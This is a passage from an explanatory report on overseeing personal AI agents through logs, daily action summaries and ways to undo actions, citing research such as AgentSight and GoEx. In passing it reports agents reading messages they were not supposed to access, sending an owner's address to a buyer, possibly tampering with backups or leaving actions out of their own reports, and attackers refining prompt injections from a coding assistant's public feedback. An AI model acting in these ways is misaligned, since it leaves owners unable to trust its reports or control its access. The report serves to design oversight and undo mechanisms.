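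The researchers recommend logs designed for agents, partly to help security teams work out why an agent misbehaved. They point out that a large commercial agent may spread one task over several computers and services, so someone has to combine the records from each. The paper does not describe an investigation that failed because a log was missing, or measure how much improved logs would have helped.

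*AgentSight* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) works outside the agent's own software and records both the agent's traffic with its model and the commands the agent runs. It slowed the agent by less than 3%, so the slowdown from logging need not be a serious obstacle.

Even a complete log can leave the cause of a failure in doubt. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the cause in logs of failed tasks that several agents had worked on together. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step that caused the failure was right only 14.2% of the time. Newer models probably do better, and the figures may not apply to a single agent on one errand.

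### Sensitive logs that nobody reads

A complete log creates a second copy of the owner's private information. Cen and colleagues measured an average of 11.4 screenshots per task, so an agent doing five tasks a day at that rate would add about 1,700 a month. A thief who stole the log would get the relevant messages without searching the mailbox, because the agent would already have collected them. A court could also order a company to hand over the logs it holds.

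The client can reduce this risk by logging a fingerprint of each email instead of its text. In a dispute, an owner who still has the email can show that it matches the fingerprint. A fingerprint alone may not hide a short value such as a dollar amount, because someone could calculate the fingerprint of every amount from $1 to $1,000 and find the match. Combining the value with a long random number before calculating the fingerprint prevents this, provided the owner keeps the number secret. The same method lets an owner delete a sensitive entry but keep its fingerprint, so the rest of the chain can still be verified.

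Outsiders should not be able to read the log either. Eykholt and colleagues tested a coding assistant that posted detailed feedback in public comments, even after an attack had failed. An attacker could try different wordings on a project of their own, read the feedback, and attack someone else's project once they had a version that worked.

Few owners would read a full log. At 18.6 steps per task and five tasks a day, it would grow by about 2,800 entries a month, and people already approve prompts without reading them, even though they see far fewer prompts than that. The client could instead show a short daily list of payments, messages sent, files deleted and permissions changed. Ordinary code can build this list from the logged actions, so the model can't leave out an action or invent one. The owner would need to read the other entries only if something on the list looked wrong.

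This list would not reveal data that an agent reads without taking any visible action, as Muse allegedly did with Aten's messages. A monthly count of the apps and folders the agent opened might, since an owner who believed the agent's access to Messages was off would see the app included.

### Undoing what an agent did

A log records harm only after it has happened, so it is much more useful when the owner can reverse the action. Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a system called GoEx around this idea in 2024. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the action in advance. An owner may not understand a command that reorganises a folder, but can see whether the folder looks right afterwards. GoEx lets the agent act, shows the result, and lets the owner undo the action. If an action can't be undone, GoEx limits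 the damage by restricting what the agent can reach.

Software can make an action reversible in three main ways.

- **Snapshots:** The system saves the state of a file, folder or whole disk before the agent changes it, and can restore that state later. Modern file systems do this cheaply by storing only the parts that change.
- **Delayed sending:** The client holds a message or payment for a set time, during which the owner can cancel it. Gmail's "Undo Send" works this way, with a delay of up to 30 seconds.
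- **Compensating actions:** The agent takes a new action that offsets the first, such as cancelling an appointment it made. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method for databases in their 1987 paper *Sagas*.

Restoring an old snapshot of the household budget would bring back the correct gas bill but also erase anything the owner had entered since, so a separate history for each file is better than one snapshot of the whole disk. An agent may also be able to damage the snapshots. Tsai asks how he would know if an app that requested Full Disk Access to read his mail had tampered with his Time Machine backup.

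A 30-second delay gives a person enough time to catch a typing mistake, but it doesn't help an owner who is asleep while the agent works. A delay of several hours would have given Matt Robb time to stop Muse from sending his address to a buyer, but it would also make an agent much less useful for arranging a same-day sale.

Compensating actions depend on other people's cooperation and on choosing the right action. GoEx has a language model work out how to reverse a request to a web service, and the model could get this wrong. Later systems build reversal into the agent's work. *STRATUS* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) repairs faults in cloud services, and if a repair makes the service worse, it undoes the change and tries something else. This works because software can measure whether a cloud service is healthy, but it has no comparable way to measure whether the owner is happy with a Tuesday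 appointment.

Most of the steps in the plumber's errand are at least partly reversible, but the exceptions are serious.

| Action | Can the owner reverse it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Archive the plumber's email | Yes | Move it back to the inbox |
| Delete the quote | For a limited time | Restore it from the trash or a backup |
| Change the household budget | Yes, if an earlier version exists | Restore that version |
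| Add the visit to the calendar | Yes | Delete the entry |
| Agree a time with the plumber | Partly | Cancel, perhaps for a fee |
| Pay the deposit | Partly | Cancel during a delay, or ask the plumber or the bank for a refund |
| Tell the plumber about a medical appointment | No, once the message has gone | Cancel it during a delay |
| Send the mailbox to a hosted model | No | Ask the provider to delete its copy |

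A user can easily delete a calendar entry, but if the agent also sent a plumber an invitation, the plumber has already received it. Likewise, removing a wrong account number from the agent's memory doesn't recover a payment it has already sent to that account.

The owner also has to notice the mistake while a good copy still exists. Gmail permanently deletes messages after 30 days in the trash. If the agent deletes the quote in December and the plumber disputes the price in February, the message is gone unless the owner has a separate backup. A silent change to last month's gas bill in the budget is worse, because the owner has no reason to look for a mistake. A daily list of changed files would help, since it could show that the agent altered an old figure when its task was only to add a new one.
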